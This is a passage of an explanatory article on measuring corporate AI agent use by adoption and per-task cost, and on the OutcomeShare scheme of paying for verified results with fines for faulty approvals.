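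Amazon says the teams that have embraced AI most have become more productive, but EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) points out that it gave no figures. A comparison with similar teams that used less AI would make the claim much more useful.

Companies that only want to measure AI adoption can do so without token counts. When the software engineer Steve Yegge called AI adoption at Google shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its people used agents every week, and Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues think both sides could be right, because a company can have many weekly users and few heavy ones. They suggest also reporting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, which an engineer can't raise by running one agent all night.

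### Connecting each session to a task

Agarwal and colleagues propose recording which task each agent session served. JetBrains already sends its agents' calls through a gateway, a central system between employees' tools and the model providers. The gateway records who made each call, when, and with which model, but not for which task. If the records included a task number, JetBrains could add up the cost of one bug repair and check whether the repair worked.

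Suppose two engineers use the same number of tokens in a month, at a cost of $1,000 each. One repaired 40 bugs at $25 each, and the other spent $900 testing a new design that the team then rejected. If the company records spending by task, a manager can compare the cost of the bug repairs with that of similar repairs elsewhere and ask the second engineer whether the test prevented a more expensive mistake.

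The records would have gaps. Only 35% of the commits in the JetBrains study mentioned an issue from the company's tracker, and employees used the agents for a lot of research and planning that may not belong to any listed task. If managers judged people by cost per task, engineers could log expensive sessions under a vague label. The company would also still have to decide what each result was worth, and Agarwal and colleagues know of no validated way to measure that.

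### Paying for verified results

Xu and colleagues go further and propose paying for results that an independent check has confirmed. Under their scheme, OutcomeShare, the AI provider receives a share of the value of each verified result, and employees can receive a bonus from that value. An employee who approves faulty work pays a fine if an audit finds it. OpenAI's finance chief has also talked about charging for completed work, but without fines for customers' employees.

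The scheme sets the fine so that

p·F = D

where p is the chance that an audit catches a faulty approval, F is the fine, and D is the damage from the fault. If a fault does $2,000 of damage and audits catch one in ten, the fine has to be $20,000.

Matching expected fines to expected damage is meant to make the employee check the work as carefully as the company would want. Suppose a check costs $50 of the employee's time and lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 2%. The check is worth doing because it prevents $160 of expected damage. With the matched fine, it also saves the employee $160 in expected fines. Without a fine, an employee who cares only about their own costs would skip the check.

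Xu and colleagues prove that this works if the employee is neutral about risk, the chance of an audit is fixed, and the company can collect the fine. Each of these assumptions could easily fail in a real company. If the chance of being caught falls from 10% to 2% while the fine stays the same, the check saves the employee only $32 in expected fines, so the employee stops checking. Few employees could pay $20,000, and most would fear such a fine far more than its average cost warrants. They might check everything excessively or refuse to approve anything difficult.

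The researchers say a separate test is needed to show whether incentives would produce the behaviour they want, because their simulated employees were just following instructions.

The scheme also assigns the same value to every verified result. Employees who can choose their tasks would do best to pick easy ones, which earn the same bonus with less work and less risk of a fine. A company could pay more for hard tasks, but it would have to judge their difficulty in advance.
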